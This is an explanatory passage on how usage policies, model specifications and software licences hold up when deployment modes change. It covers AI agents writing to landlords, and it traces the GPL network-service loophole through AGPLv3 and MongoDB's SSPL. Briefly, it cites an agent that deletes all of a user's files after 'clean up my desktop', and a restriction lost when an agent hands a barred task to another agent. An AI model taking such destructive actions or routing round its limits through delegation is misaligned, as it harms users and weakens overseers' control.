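# Keeping AI usage policies and model specifications sound when deployment modes change

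## Software licences, usage policies and model specifications

Companies that supply software and artificial intelligence (AI) models attach written rules to them. A software licence sets out what people may do with a program. A usage policy sets out what a provider's customers and users may do with its AI models, and a model specification is a published description of how a model itself should behave. A deployment mode is the way a program or model reaches the people it affects, such as a copy on their own computer or a chat window on a website. People who draft these rules usually have a particular deployment mode in mind, but the mode can change while the wording stays the same.

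The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the difficulty. It requires consumer-facing chatbots and agents that communicate directly with external users to disclose that they are AI, at a minimum at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface. This works in a chat window because the person who needs the notice is looking at the screen where it appears.

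Suppose a user asks the same model to find a cheaper flat and leaves it to work alone from an email account. It writes to a dozen landlords, who never open a chat session or see the product's interface. Only the user has seen the notice that the model is an AI, and the user already knew. It is unclear whether the landlords count as "external users", since Anthropic uses "users" for people who submit inputs to its products. If the model then cancels the old lease through a web form, it may be communicating with nobody, and the disclosure rule does not apply to that act. Another clause of the policy prohibits an agent from using a fake persona to convince people they are dealing with a human, but it does not require the agent to disclose that it is an AI.

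### The three instruments

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that people can read and change. For many programs, a tool then translates the source code into machine instructions, which are hard for people to read. Because the code is under copyright, other people need permission to copy it, change it or pass it on. A software licence grants that permission on conditions, which apply to anyone who does something that copyright reserves to the owner. One such condition, copyleft, requires anyone who passes on a program to offer its source code under the same licence.

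Someone who distributes a copyleft program but withholds the source code exceeds the licence's permission. The copyright holder can sue for infringement, seek damages and ask a court to stop the distribution. If a court treats a licence term as a promise rather than a condition of the permission, the holder can sue for breach of contract, typically with weaker remedies. Either way, the licence's requirements apply only when someone does something that needs permission. This is why the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence, did not require companies that ran modified programs as network services to share their source code.

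A usage policy binds people through a service contract. The provider keeps the model on its own computers and sells access, often through an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests that one program can send to another. OpenAI calls a business or person who builds a product on another company's model a "developer", and Anthropic calls them an "operator". Anthropic applies its policy to everyone who submits inputs: people who use its apps, developers on the API, customers who reach Claude through cloud companies and resellers, and the end users of products built on Claude. Those end users may never have dealt with Anthropic, so in practice it enforces the policy on them largely through the developer's account.

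If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may issue a warning or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access without going to court, whereas a copyright holder has to prove infringement. Automatic safeguards also block some outputs as the model produces them, though Anthropic says that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. These measures work only if the customer needs the service, and a customer who runs a model on private hardware does not.

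A model specification addresses the model, although the two leading examples differ on who should read it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names humans as the primary audience, including its own employees, developers and policymakers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has Claude as its primary reader, and the January 2026 edition by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) lists several Claude models among its authors. Both companies let anyone reuse their text without permission, so neither text relies on copyright for its force. Each takes effect through training, in which the company adjusts the model to bring its behaviour closer to the description.

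Neither document sets a penalty for a breach. When training teaches a model something contrary to the specification, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the text. Anthropic promises to be open about departures, for example in its system cards, the reports it publishes on its models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company's production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. A year later, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same words about the rewritten version. Some of the mismatch is deliberate, because OpenAI usually writes the text to be up to three months ahead of its models.

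A specification is therefore a weaker guarantee than a contract, but a model keeps its training even in deployment modes that no provider monitors. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, makes a related point about Anthropic's constitution, arguing that other tools may deal with discrete exchanges between a user and a model, while a constitution can also apply to complex and unpredictable settings. Coverage is still limited, because Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, and OpenAI's specification describes the model and not the whole product.

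### Deployment modes

A rule depends on who is present when the software runs, who sees the output, and whether anything happens before a person reads it.

When a supplier ships a copy of a program, the user runs it on a computer that the supplier does not control. The supplier sees none of the output and cannot intervene. Open-weight models are distributed in the same way. The maker publishes the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model.

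A network service runs on the provider's computers, and the people who use it receive results but no copy of the program. Every request goes to the provider, which can log it, refuse it or close the account. The provider may still know little about who or what receives the results. Some developers on OpenAI's API feed the model's output straight into an application, while others show it to people, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model "has no way of knowing" whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

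In chat, the user reads the model's reply before anything else happens, so a mistaken answer does its damage through someone who can ignore it, check it or ask again. But the user may not see the developer's instructions to the model, and the developer's goals may differ from the user's.

In tool use, a program receives the model's output first. In OpenAI's description, a message from OpenAI or the developer lists the available tools, such as a web browser, and explains how to call each one. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, the tool runs, and its response is added to the conversation. The model then runs again, and the process repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. The software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions is called the harness. When the model writes text that names an email address and a message, an email is sent only if a harness acts on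 that text. A user who is at the screen throughout may still see only some of these exchanges, and a call can take effect before the user has read anything. Some calls are difficult or impossible to reverse, and OpenAI gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples.

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions through tools to complete a task, with limited human input, usually at the start and perhaps at the end. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, called dots, that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. The user gives a dot goals and defines what it can do on its own, and a separate check takes place before it acts. The user therefore exercises much of the human judgement when setting these limits instead of when reading the output. In an example from the 2025 *Model Spec*, the user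 says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. In chat, the same misunderstanding would have produced only bad advice. Agents also affect people who have not agreed to anything, such as the landlords in the earlier case.

When several agents work together, a person may approve the original request and read the final report, but everything in between, including instructions, passes from one model to another. A restriction can be lost if an agent that is barred from a task hands it to another agent. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the October 2026 version of OpenAI's specification has a new note against getting round restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

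In an embedded deployment, the model is part of a device or machine, or controls one, so its output becomes movement, heat or a dose of medicine. People nearby may have no screen or account, and the effect can reach them before anyone could read anything. Anthropic therefore sets special requirements for hardware that acts on its models' outputs "without human approval" and can, for instance, steer a vehicle where people may be present or give a drug to a patient.

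These modes overlap. A shipped copy differs from a network service in who holds the program, while moving from chat to embedded deployment changes how much is done with the output before a human reads it. A warehouse robot that runs an open-weight model is both a shipped copy and an embedded deployment. A rule fails there if it relies on the provider to cut off access or on a reader to catch mistakes.

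### The parts of a rule

A rule's trigger is the event or condition that makes it apply. Copyleft applies when someone passes on a copy, and Anthropic's disclosure rule applies to consumer-facing products that communicate directly with external users. Some triggers explicitly name the deployment mode. In 2025 OpenAI committed to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, but only encouraged developers using the same model through its API to do so.

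The bound party is whoever must comply. Anthropic's policy binds people and businesses, and makes users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. A specification binds the model, so its drafters have to say what the model is. The 2025 *Model Spec* called it the assistant, "the entity that the end user or developer interacts with", which describes a chatbot better than an agent working overnight. Constantin reported that the October 2026 rewrite calls the model GPT instead.

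Covered conduct is what the bound party must do or avoid. In the landlord case, this part of the disclosure rule fails. The rule's trigger explicitly mentions agents, but the bound party can comply just by putting a notice in a place the landlords never visit.

Some policies exempt cases that their rules would otherwise cover. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations in fields such as credit, insurance and medicine before anyone acts on them. Where the law permits, it waives this review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for a reduced payment. OpenAI's specification makes many of its exceptions through the chain of command, which ranks whose instructions the model follows when they conflict. Nobody can override a rule at the top level, called root. Context alone can override a guideline, which is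 at the lowest level with any authority. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the default against swearing no longer applies.

A copyright holder enforces a software licence in court, and a provider enforces a usage policy by restricting accounts. When a model departs from its specification, the company that trains it has to find the departure before correcting it. OpenAI has published Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of its specification's assertions as possible with a small number of examples.

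Amendment is the procedure for changing the rule. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes a yearly revision. The company published the current text on 8 October and put it into effect on 12 November, giving customers five weeks' notice. One reason it gave was that Claude had taken on longer and more independent work since the previous revision. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the specification, and a cross-company group approves the final version. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 rewrite, gave the similar reason that its models were taking "more consequential actions in the world".

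### Gap and overreach

A rule has a gap when it does not cover a case that its drafters meant it to cover. It overreaches when it covers a case that its purpose does not require it to cover.

- Gap: a clinic requires a nurse to read a model's dosing advice before any patient sees it. The clinic then connects the model to an infusion pump, which changes the dose without giving the nurse anything to read.
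- Overreach: a rule requires human approval whenever a model's output moves a piece of hardware. It applies to a window blind that closes at noon.

Anthropic's policy handles both cases. Its list of high-risk hardware includes equipment that administers a drug to a person, and the policy excludes household devices that operate within the manufacturer's safety limits, provided that the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. Without that proviso, the policy would also exempt household devices such as a smart lock that could trap someone in a room. Drafters who widen a rule's trigger to close a gap tend to make the rule cover too much, and the exemption they then add can open another gap.

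Identifying either fault requires knowing what the rule is for. A court can consider the purpose of a licence, and a provider the purpose of its policy, but usually after the event. A model can consider purpose while it acts, and OpenAI now wants its models to exercise good judgement in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. But it does not want purpose to replace the rules. OpenAI argued in March 2026 that if "be helpful and safe" were the only rule, people could not debate where the boundaries lie, and the model would end up drawing them. Examples are supposed to fill the space between a broad purpose and a precise rule. Mowshowitz objected that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so neither the model nor a human reader learns from them what OpenAI wants in a difficult case.

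## Why the GPL's source-code duty did not reach network services

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) published version 2 of the GPL (GPLv2) in June 1991, when people generally received software as a copy to run on their own computers. The duty to share source code begins when someone passes on such a copy. Under section 3 of the *GNU General Public License v2.0 only* (1991), anyone who distributes the program in executable form must also provide the source. They can include it in the same package, or enclose a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it to anyone at the cost of copying. Under section 2(b), anyone who makes a work containing GPL code and distributes or publishes it must license the whole work under the GPL.

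Suppose a travel company takes a GPLv2 program that searches for hotel rooms, improves the search and puts it on a website.

1. The company downloads the program. It needs the licence's permission to change or distribute the program, but not to run it.
2. Its programmers change the source code. Section 2 permits this, provided that they mark the changed files and keep any copyright notice that the program normally displays. Section 2(b) does not apply while the company keeps the modified program to itself.
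3. The company runs the modified program on its own servers. Section 0 states that the act of running the program "is not restricted".
4. Visitors type in a city and receive a list of hotels. The licence covers a program's output only if the contents amount to a work based on the program, and a list of hotels does not.
5. No visitor receives a copy of the program, so section 3 never applies.

The company can therefore keep its improvements secret however many people use the website. This does not apply to any GPL code that the website sends to run in a visitor's browser, because the visitor receives a copy of that code.

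### The dispute over the "ASP loophole"

Critics called this result the "ASP loophole", after "application service provider", an early name for a company that offers programs as a network service. GPLv2's preamble leaves it unclear whether this was a gap. Its stated aim is to keep software "free for all its users", and a visitor to the hotel website is using the program. But the duties it goes on to describe are those a distributor owes to people who receive copies.

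Buono and Sieverding (2008), two lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, sided with the critics in *All OSS Developers Are Equal*, arguing that the result was a "legal glitch" that contradicted the principle that people who improve shared code should give their improvements back. Bradley Kuhn, a former executive director of the FSF, saw its origin differently. According to the Southern California Linux Expo's summary of his talk, *The Affero GPLv3* (2013), it "wasn't really a loophole", because the question was not pertinent in 1991. Kuhn still thought the effect was serious. On a server, the GPL works much like the permissive BSD licences, which let people keep their changes to themselves.

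Eben Moglen, the FSF's lawyer, denied that anything had gone wrong, and argued at a conference in July 2007 that Google was exercising a freedom the GPL exists to protect. *More on the Eben Moglen / Tim O'Reilly argument* (Moen, 2007) quotes him as saying that "you've got to have the right to run programs for someone else". He also defended the right to modify software privately, arguing that a duty to disclose modifications would force people to reveal their thinking. He preferred persuasion to a new duty, and told The Register, in *GPL whiz Moglen nails Web 2.0 O'Reilly on 'frivolous' charges* (2007), that Google would do well to be more open about the free software it used.

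Moen replied that people who favour BSD licences take this position. They tell programmers not to worry if a competitor takes their code and keeps the improvements to itself, whereas the FSF had invented copyleft for programmers who do worry about it.

Kuhn's point explains why GPLv2 has no rule for network services, but not what the rule should be once they exist. Moglen's argument addresses that question, but it treats a program that the public uses every day as a private one. Every version of the GPL lets people keep privately used changes private. In *FSF releases GNU Affero GPL addressing SaaS*, the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) considered the central question in the controversy to be whether running a program on a public server was private or public use.

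### The Affero clause of 2002

Affero, a company founded in 2001, was the first to try to fix this problem. It wanted the duty to apply to its own service, which let members of online communities reward each other's contributions with ratings and donations to charity. Its president, Henry Poole, had discussed the problem in 2000 with Richard Stallman, the founder of the FSF.

According to Kuhn (2007), in *stet and AGPLv3*, the wording grew out of a meeting on 8 January 2002, where he, Stallman and Moglen discussed updating the GPL. Network services were a key issue. A few days later, Kuhn pointed out to Moglen that section 2(c) of GPLv2 already restricts some modifications by requiring people to keep a program's copyright and warranty notices. He suggested treating source code the same way. Programmers have long written programs that print their own source code, known as quines. If a program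 had a feature that gave users its source, a new section 2(d) could forbid anyone to remove it. Moglen has also claimed credit for the idea, but Kuhn disputes this.

In March 2002 the Free Software Foundation (2002) announced its support for the Affero General Public License, which was GPLv2 plus this one provision, and said it was considering the provision for GPLv3. Affero's own software let any user download the complete source code from any screen, and Poole wanted a licence that would "weld the virtual door open".

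Section 2(d) applied only if the program, as the modifier received it, was intended to interact with users through a network and let them request its complete source code. The modifier then had to keep that feature and offer all users an equivalent opportunity to request "immediate transmission by HTTP", the protocol that web browsers use. If the original author had not built in a download feature, a company could modify and host the program without having to provide any source code.

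Two days after the announcement, Cavalier (2002) observed in *Affero GPL. Big loophole?* that the clause required only an opportunity to *request* the source. He wrote a short program that answered the user's request with a message that section 2(d) did not oblige the company to supply anything, and he asked why this would not comply.

In a second message, *Affero GPL. Badgeware?*, Cavalier (2002) also questioned the ban on removing the download feature. He asked whether a programmer who replaced the feature with a better one had "removed" the original. Poole answered that people could modify the feature as long as they offered an equivalent. Cavalier replied that the ban on removal would then be redundant, and that courts tend to assume every clause has a meaning of its own. The drafters had tried to secure access to source code by protecting the mechanism that delivered it in 2002.

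### The optional clause in the GPLv3 drafts

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) published its first draft of GPLv3 in January 2006. Its *Rationale for 1st discussion draft* (2006) explains that the FSF had decided not to put a duty covering public network use in the GPL itself because people held strong and conflicting views on the subject. Clause 7d instead let authors who added code to a GPL program attach a requirement to their own part that the program contain working facilities through which users could obtain its source. This would also have helped programmers combine GPL code with code under the Affero licence, which they could not do because each licence's copyleft clause required the whole program to be under that licence's terms.

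On a Debian mailing list, Nathanael Nerode proposed that the duty apply when someone propagated a program in a way that caused it to "have users other than You", a trigger that did not mention any mechanism. The reply, *Re: Clause 7d* (2006), called this much better but pointed out that it would not work. The draft defined "propagate" to exclude running a program, which was what the Affero licence was meant to cover. The condition about other users would have survived a change of deployment mode, but the term "propagate" excluded the new mode.

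The second draft of 27 July 2006 reworded the option as clause 7(b)4. According to FSFE's *The changes between GPLv2 and draft 2 of GPLv3*, authors could now require that users of a modified network program be able to obtain its source "through the same network session". The clause no longer protected a particular download feature, but it still specified how users had to be able to get the source. In another Debian thread, *New GPLv3 and LGPLv3 discussion drafts available* (2006), one participant called the clause "much, much improved" but still worried that the session requirement might make software non-free by Debian's standards.

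The FSF removed the clause from its third draft in March 2007. It announced a separate licence instead, and added section 13 to the GPL so that programmers could link GPL code with code under the new licence.

### Why the FSF removed it

In the rationale for the third draft, the Free Software Foundation described "irreconcilable views" among commenters. It had expected many commercial users to oppose a compulsory clause, but was surprised that they also opposed an optional one. Companies that sold free software to those users opposed it too, as did some developers who objected on ethical and practical grounds. Many feared that the clause would allow a range of Affero-like conditions whose details and costs nobody could predict. Some wrongly believed that a condition on one part of a program would extend to all of it.

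Another group of developers supported the aim and would have preferred a duty in the GPL itself, but objected that the phrase "same network session" was technically imprecise and that the clause recognised only source delivered over a network. The FSF concluded that no redraft would satisfy both groups.

Brett Smith, who handled licence compliance at the FSF, gave a more technical reason in *GPLv3 and Software as a Service* (2007), arguing that clause 7(b)4 dictated technology choices. He wrote that if a programmer changed a program to communicate over DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, there would be no practical way to deliver source code over that connection. Smith added that a separate licence would be easier for people who wanted to avoid the duty, since they could "just blacklist the AGPL".

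FSFE emphasised developers' objections more. It reported that most developers who commented strongly opposed a network duty in GPLv3, and that the FSF considered their unhappiness sufficient reason to leave it out. Developers who disliked GPLv3 would not use it, and the licence could not protect anyone's freedom if nobody used it.

Critics suspected that large companies had influenced the FSF. Buono and Sieverding thought it had "most likely" left the ASP loophole open because it needed support for its other changes, including from Google. Fabrizio Capobianco, who had written his own network copyleft licence, made a stronger claim. RedMonk's *AGPL* (2009) quotes him as saying that Google "pushed for the ASP loophole to be ratified" in GPLv3.

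The FSF's own account confirms that businesses pressed it to drop the clause, since commercial users opposed it. The claim about Google in particular has much weaker support, because Buono and Sieverding infer it from the FSF's interests and Capobianco only asserts it. The FSF had also declined to make the duty compulsory in the first draft, before companies had any text to object to. In 2007 it dropped the optional clause as well, which both opponents and supporters had attacked.

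### Network use under the final GPLv3

GPLv3, published on 29 June 2007, uses the terms "propagate" and "convey" in place of "distribute", whose legal meaning varies from country to country. Propagating a program means doing anything with it that needs copyright permission, apart from running it or modifying a private copy. Conveying it means propagating it in a way that enables other people to make or receive copies. The duty to provide source code begins when someone conveys the program.

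The July 2006 draft of GPLv3 defined "convey" without mentioning network use. The final text adds that "mere interaction with a user through a computer network" is not conveying if no copy is transferred. The travel company therefore still owes nothing under GPLv3, but now because the FSF wrote an exclusion, not because the drafters failed to foresee the case and left it without a rule, as in GPLv2.

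### Section 13 of AGPLv3

The FSF released the separate licence on 19 November 2007 as the GNU Affero General Public License version 3 (AGPLv3). It has the same definitions as GPLv3, including the exclusion for network use, but section 13 has an extra paragraph that applies regardless of the licence's other terms. That paragraph requires anyone who modifies the program to ensure that the modified version offers its source code to the people who use it over a network.

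#### "If you modify the Program"

The preamble of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) says that the licence "requires the operator of a network server" to provide the source. However, section 13 binds only those who modify the program, so it does not apply to a company that hosts an unmodified copy. Kaufman gave this reading as a lawyer at the software company Red Hat in *Do I need to provide access to source code under the AGPLv3*, and added that offering the source anyway is a good idea.

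*Reading AGPL*, a guide to the licence for newcomers, suggests why the drafters chose an indirect trigger. The FSF regards the freedom to run a program for any purpose as fundamental, and it wanted its licences to rest on copyright alone. Copyright clearly gives authors control over changes to their work, so the drafters attached the duty to making changes. That leaves out hosts who run the program unmodified, but Kuhn's quine partly makes up for this. If the original author builds in a link to the source, an unmodified copy keeps it, and a host who deletes the link has modified the program and must offer the source.

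The guide describes a case that this does not cover, in which one person modifies a blogging program and gives the modified version, with its source, to a friend who hosts it. If someone complains, the friend can point out that he modified nothing. The author could appeal to the preamble, but according to the guide this would probably fail if a court finds section 13 clear. A commenter on Kaufman's article used a similar case to argue that his interpretation must be wrong. The commenter reasoned that the network duty would achieve very little if a company could hire an intermediary to modify an AGPLv3 library and then use the result in a closed web application. This shows that the wording would defeat its purpose in such a case, but not that a court would read it differently.

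Commenters also disagreed about whether building on a library (code written for other programs to use) counts as modifying it. The licence defines "modify" as copying from or adapting a work in a way that requires copyright permission, other than making an exact copy. Some thought that a company that builds a new application around an unchanged AGPLv3 library has created a work based on the library and so has modified it. Others thought the company has not modified the library and so has no duty to provide source code.

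The definition's reliance on copyright permission led to a broader objection. Section 117 of the US Copyright Act lets the owner of a copy adapt a program when this is an essential step in using it on a machine. Alexander (2008), a mailing-list commentator, argued that most changes companies make for their own servers therefore need no permission and do not count as modifying. If so, section 13 would rarely apply in the United States to the case it was written for. The scope of the argument depends on how broadly courts interpret "essential step".

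#### "Interacting with it remotely through a computer network"

The original Affero licence was meant for web applications. The Free Software Foundation's *Guide to the second discussion draft of the GNU Affero GPL* (2007) extended the principle to all software that interacts with users over a network. Many commenters worried that this wording would cover mail servers and web servers as well as programs with screens and buttons. The foundation's *Rationale for the second draft of the GNU Affero GPL version 3* (2007) confirmed that the wording deliberately covered them. Hardly anyone could have imagined using software through the web when it was new, and a list of approved kinds of interaction would soon have become obsolete.

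This trigger is more likely to cover a new deployment mode than "HTTP" or "same network session", but it also increases the risk of overreach. A person who makes a small change to a mail server must find a way to offer its source prominently, although the people using it see only their own mail program. The FSF answered that authors who do not want this result can choose the ordinary GPL. That option helps the author, who picks the licence, more than the person who later runs the server.

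A condition in brackets limits the duty to modified versions that support remote interaction, but it does not mention whether the modifier runs them as a service.

#### The offer of source

The rest of the paragraph describes what the modified version must do:

- It must "prominently offer" the source. The previous draft said "give", and the FSF changed the word so that modifiers would not have to make sure every user actually took a copy.
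- The offer goes to "all users" who interact with the program remotely. The modifier need not contact the original author. But the GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* points out that if anyone can use the server, the author can too, and can then download the changes.
- The source must be available free of charge from a network server, by a "standard or customary means" of copying software. The server can be a different one, so a program that communicates over DNS can still comply. Cavalier's polite refusal would not comply, because the offer has to work by providing access.
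- The offer covers the "Corresponding Source", which includes the code needed to generate, install, run and modify the program. The FSF included necessary libraries so that nobody could hide changes in one.

The source offered under section 13 must carry AGPLv3 because section 5 requires anyone who passes on a modified version to license the whole of it under those terms. Section 13 itself does not specify a licence.

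It is unclear how much code counts as "Corresponding Source" when a company builds its product from many small programs that call each other over a network. *Reading AGPL* raises the question without answering it, and the later Server Side Public License (SSPL) addresses it by requiring the release of much more of the surrounding code. The GNU Project also accepts that source code has limited value to someone whose data is on another person's server. The code does not give the user control of the computing done there or reveal what other software is examining or changing the data.

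### One program and four companies

Suppose a programmer releases an appointment-booking program that runs on a server and sends none of its own code to browsers. Four companies use it.

- Alder sells executable copies to dentists, who run the program themselves.
- Birch hosts an unmodified copy and charges hairdressers to use it.
- Cedar adds automatic reminders and hosts the modified program for garages.
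- Dogwood adds a waiting list and runs the modified program on its own servers. Its only customer is Elm, a chain of clinics. Patients use Elm's website, which sends their requests to Dogwood's program and displays the answers.

| Company | GPLv2 | GPLv3 | AGPLv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder ships copies | Owes source | Owes source | Owes source |
| Birch hosts it unmodified | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Owes nothing on the usual reading |
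| Cedar modifies and hosts it | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Owes source to its users; disputed for some US cases |
| Dogwood modifies it behind Elm's website | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Owes source, but it is unclear to whom |

Alder's position hardly changes, because all three licences place the source-code duty on people who pass on copies. AGPLv3 adds a duty only if Alder modifies the program before selling it. Alder's modified version must then also offer its source to people who use the dentists' servers remotely.

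Section 13 does not apply to Birch if Kaufman is right that unmodified hosting does not trigger it. This is less certain if Birch builds the program into a larger product, because of the disagreement over libraries. Section 13 was written for companies like Cedar, which must give the garages its source code, including the code for the reminders, unless its changes fall within Alexander's argument about US law.

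Dogwood has modified the program, and its version supports remote interaction, so the duty applies. It is less clear who the users are. Elm's website sends requests directly to the program, which fits the FSF's broad reading of "interacting". The patients also cause the program to act, but only through Elm's software, and AGPLv3 does not define "user". If the patients count as users, Dogwood has to place a prominent offer on a website it does not control. Section 13 does not require Elm to display the offer, because Elm has not modified the program. The patients are in a similar position to the landlords who never saw the AI notice.

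None of this depends on Dogwood keeping the program secret from Elm. If Dogwood sold Elm a copy to run, it would owe Elm the source under all three licences.

### Adoption

A duty in GPLv3 would have applied to every program that moved to that version, whereas the separate licence, AGPLv3, applies only where an author chooses it. When the Free Software Foundation (FSF) released AGPLv3, it recommended that developers consider the licence for any software that people would commonly run over a network. The first program under AGPLv3 was stet, which the FSF had used to collect public comments on the GPLv3 drafts. The Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences, approved AGPLv3 in March 2008.

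Few projects adopted AGPLv3 at first. In April 2009 the industry analyst firm RedMonk reported counts from Ohloh, a directory of open-source projects. Ohloh listed 102,645 projects under the GPL and 110 under the AGPL. It listed 1,189 under GPLv3 and 49 under AGPLv3, a ratio of about 24 to one. These counts cover only AGPLv3's first 17 months and do not measure its use in 2026.

RedMonk saw little evidence of a problem, because programmers who feared network services could choose the AGPL and few had done so. But low adoption does not show that authors were content with the GPL, because the AGPL's terms, as RedMonk acknowledged, kept some potential users away altogether. Smith had presented the ease of blacklisting the AGPL as an advantage, and Buono and Sieverding reported that Google soon refused to accept AGPLv3 code on its public hosting site, citing the licence's "very little market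 share".

By 2013 Kuhn was disappointed with how few people used the licence and with how they used it. He said its most common users were companies engaged in "proprietary relicensing". Such a company owns the copyright in a program and releases it under AGPLv3, then sells a different licence to customers who do not want to share their changes.

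## How later licences tried to bind cloud providers

Under AGPLv3, Birch can host someone else's unmodified program without any obligations, and by the late 2010s some very large businesses could do the same. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rent out computing over the internet, sold popular open-source programs as managed services, meaning that the provider installs, runs, backs up and updates the program and the customer just uses it. The companies that wrote these programs often sold managed services too, so they had to compete with cloud providers to host their own code.

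### Why MongoDB replaced the AGPL

MongoDB makes a database of the same name, which it used to release under AGPLv3. On 16 October 2018 MongoDB (2018) announced that all later releases, including patches to older versions, would carry the new Server Side Public License (SSPL). MongoDB's co-founder Eliot Horowitz submitted the SSPL to the Open Source Initiative (OSI) for approval.

The submission, which Schultz (2018) quotes in *Approval*, gave two reasons why the AGPL had not led cloud providers to share their code. First, the AGPL's network duty covers only modified programs, and the copyright law behind that limit is unsettled. Second, it is unclear whether the duty extends to the separate programs that a provider uses to manage, monitor and host a database.

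Horowitz gave the example of a service that combines an AGPL data store with a networking library and a management screen. If all three are linked into one program, copyleft covers them all. If an engineer moves the management screen into a separate program that exchanges messages with the data store, copyleft may no longer cover the screen. Inside Global Tech's *Understanding MongoDB's New Copyleft Open Source License* (2018) described the SSPL as an apparent response to users who had designed their services to avoid the AGPL's duty. In its *Server Side Public License FAQ*, MongoDB accuses cloud vendors of starting to "test the boundaries" of the AGPL and explains that it chose to write a new licence instead of going to court.

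Kuhn doubted that this was a general problem. In *Toward Community-Oriented, Public & Transparent Copyleft Policy Planning* (2018) he wrote that he knew of no AGPL project run by a charity or owned by many copyright holders that had struggled in this way, and he thought only companies engaged in proprietary relicensing had. Horowitz (2019), in *Approval*, replied that MongoDB earned its money mainly from Atlas, its managed service, and from subscriptions that included proprietary tools. But that gives MongoDB a different commercial interest in the licence, because as the copyright owner it can run Atlas without complying with the SSPL, while a rival host has to comply.

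### Section 13 of the SSPL

MongoDB took the text of GPLv3 and added a new section 13. The trigger is making "the functionality of the Program" available "to third parties as a service", whether or not the host has modified anything. The section lists three ways of doing this, without ruling out others:

- enabling third parties to interact with the functionality "remotely through a computer network"
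- offering a service that derives its value "entirely or primarily" from the program
- offering a service that accomplishes the program's "primary purpose" for users.

The host must then let everyone download the "Service Source Code" free of charge, so it no longer matters who counts as Dogwood's users.

Service Source Code includes the source of the program itself and of "all programs that you use to make the Program" available as a service. This covers software for management, automation, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting, as well as user interfaces and APIs, so that "a user could run an instance of the service" with the published code. If the appointment-booking program were under the SSPL, Birch would have to publish the scripts that set up a new hairdresser's account, the tool that makes nightly backups and the monitor that alerts an engineer when a server fails, all under the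 SSPL. It is less clear whether Birch would have to publish its billing system, since a hairdresser could run the service without it.

Suppose another company, Fir, sells practice-management software to vets for a monthly fee. The product keeps patient records, sends invoices and tracks prescriptions. It also takes bookings, using an unmodified copy of the booking program on Fir's servers, and vets can use nearly all of that program's functions through Fir's website. On the usual reading of AGPLv3, Fir doesn't have to publish any code. Under the SSPL, the first item on the list seems to apply to Fir, because the vets interact with the program's functionality over a network. Fir might then have to publish the code of much of its product because of one feature.

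### The Open Source Initiative's review

MongoDB denied that the SSPL had this effect. Horowitz wrote in January 2019 that section 13 applied only when someone offered MongoDB itself as a service "without adding any material, additional functionality". He said the three items described a single concept in technical, value-based and functional terms. He also called the trigger narrower than the AGPL's and easier to apply, because a company can more easily tell what its service is for than whether it has modified a program. But section 13 joins the items with "or", so it covers a service that meets only the broad technical one.

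Within three weeks Horowitz acknowledged that there "may be a gap between that intent and the language" and proposed new wording, which Perens (2019) quotes in *Approval*. Under the new wording, remote interaction was still necessary but no longer sufficient. The service also had to have substantially the same primary purpose or features as the program, or its software had to derive its value primarily from the program. Fir would probably have no obligations under this version, since vets buy a system for running a practice.

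Schultz had assumed from the start that the trigger left out companies like Fir, and he objected to this. He imagined a social network that uses an SSPL program as one of many features and has modified it to report members of a marginalised group to an oppressive organisation. Those members would have no right to the source code, while a customer who paid a cloud provider for the program alone would. Schultz thought a free software licence should give both the same rights. He objected because he wanted to protect anyone who uses the program, whereas MongoDB's correction reflected its aim of reaching companies that resell it.

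Schultz also asked how far "all programs" extended. The list of examples does not limit the phrase, so it could include an operating system, a network adapter's firmware or a processor's microcode. A host may have no right to publish some of these, and it cannot put Linux under the SSPL because other people own Linux and license it under GPLv2. MongoDB responded to such concerns in November 2018 with a second version, which excluded system libraries and major components such as the operating system. It also let hosts use another approved open-source or free licence for code they could not release under the SSPL.

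Reviewers also checked the licence against the Open Source Definition, the OSI's list of criteria. Under criterion 9, a licence must not restrict other software distributed along with the licensed program. MongoDB argued that the SSPL imposes conditions, not restrictions, and that the criterion does not rule out a duty to share the source of unlinked programs. Horowitz added that programmers now combine programs mainly over networks rather than by linking, and that copyleft should follow this change. Bruce Perens replied that section 13 itself requires hosts to distribute the other programs, by making them available for download. He advised MongoDB to remove the wording that covered separate programs.

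Perens also cited criterion 6, which forbids restrictions on fields of endeavour. He argued that section 13 was meant to burden every vendor offering the software as a service except MongoDB. MongoDB replied that the licence did not discriminate on its face, and that open-source licences already place different duties on distributors and users.

In March 2019 Horowitz (2019) withdrew the SSPL from review for lack of community consensus, although he still believed it met the Open Source Definition. In *Approval*, Berkus (2019) regretted the withdrawal because the licence had raised real questions about copyleft for hosted software. MongoDB had planned to adopt version 2 if the OSI approved it. Its FAQ still gives section 13 of version 1, so version 2's narrower trigger and exclusion for operating systems did not take effect.

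### Licences that forbid a business activity

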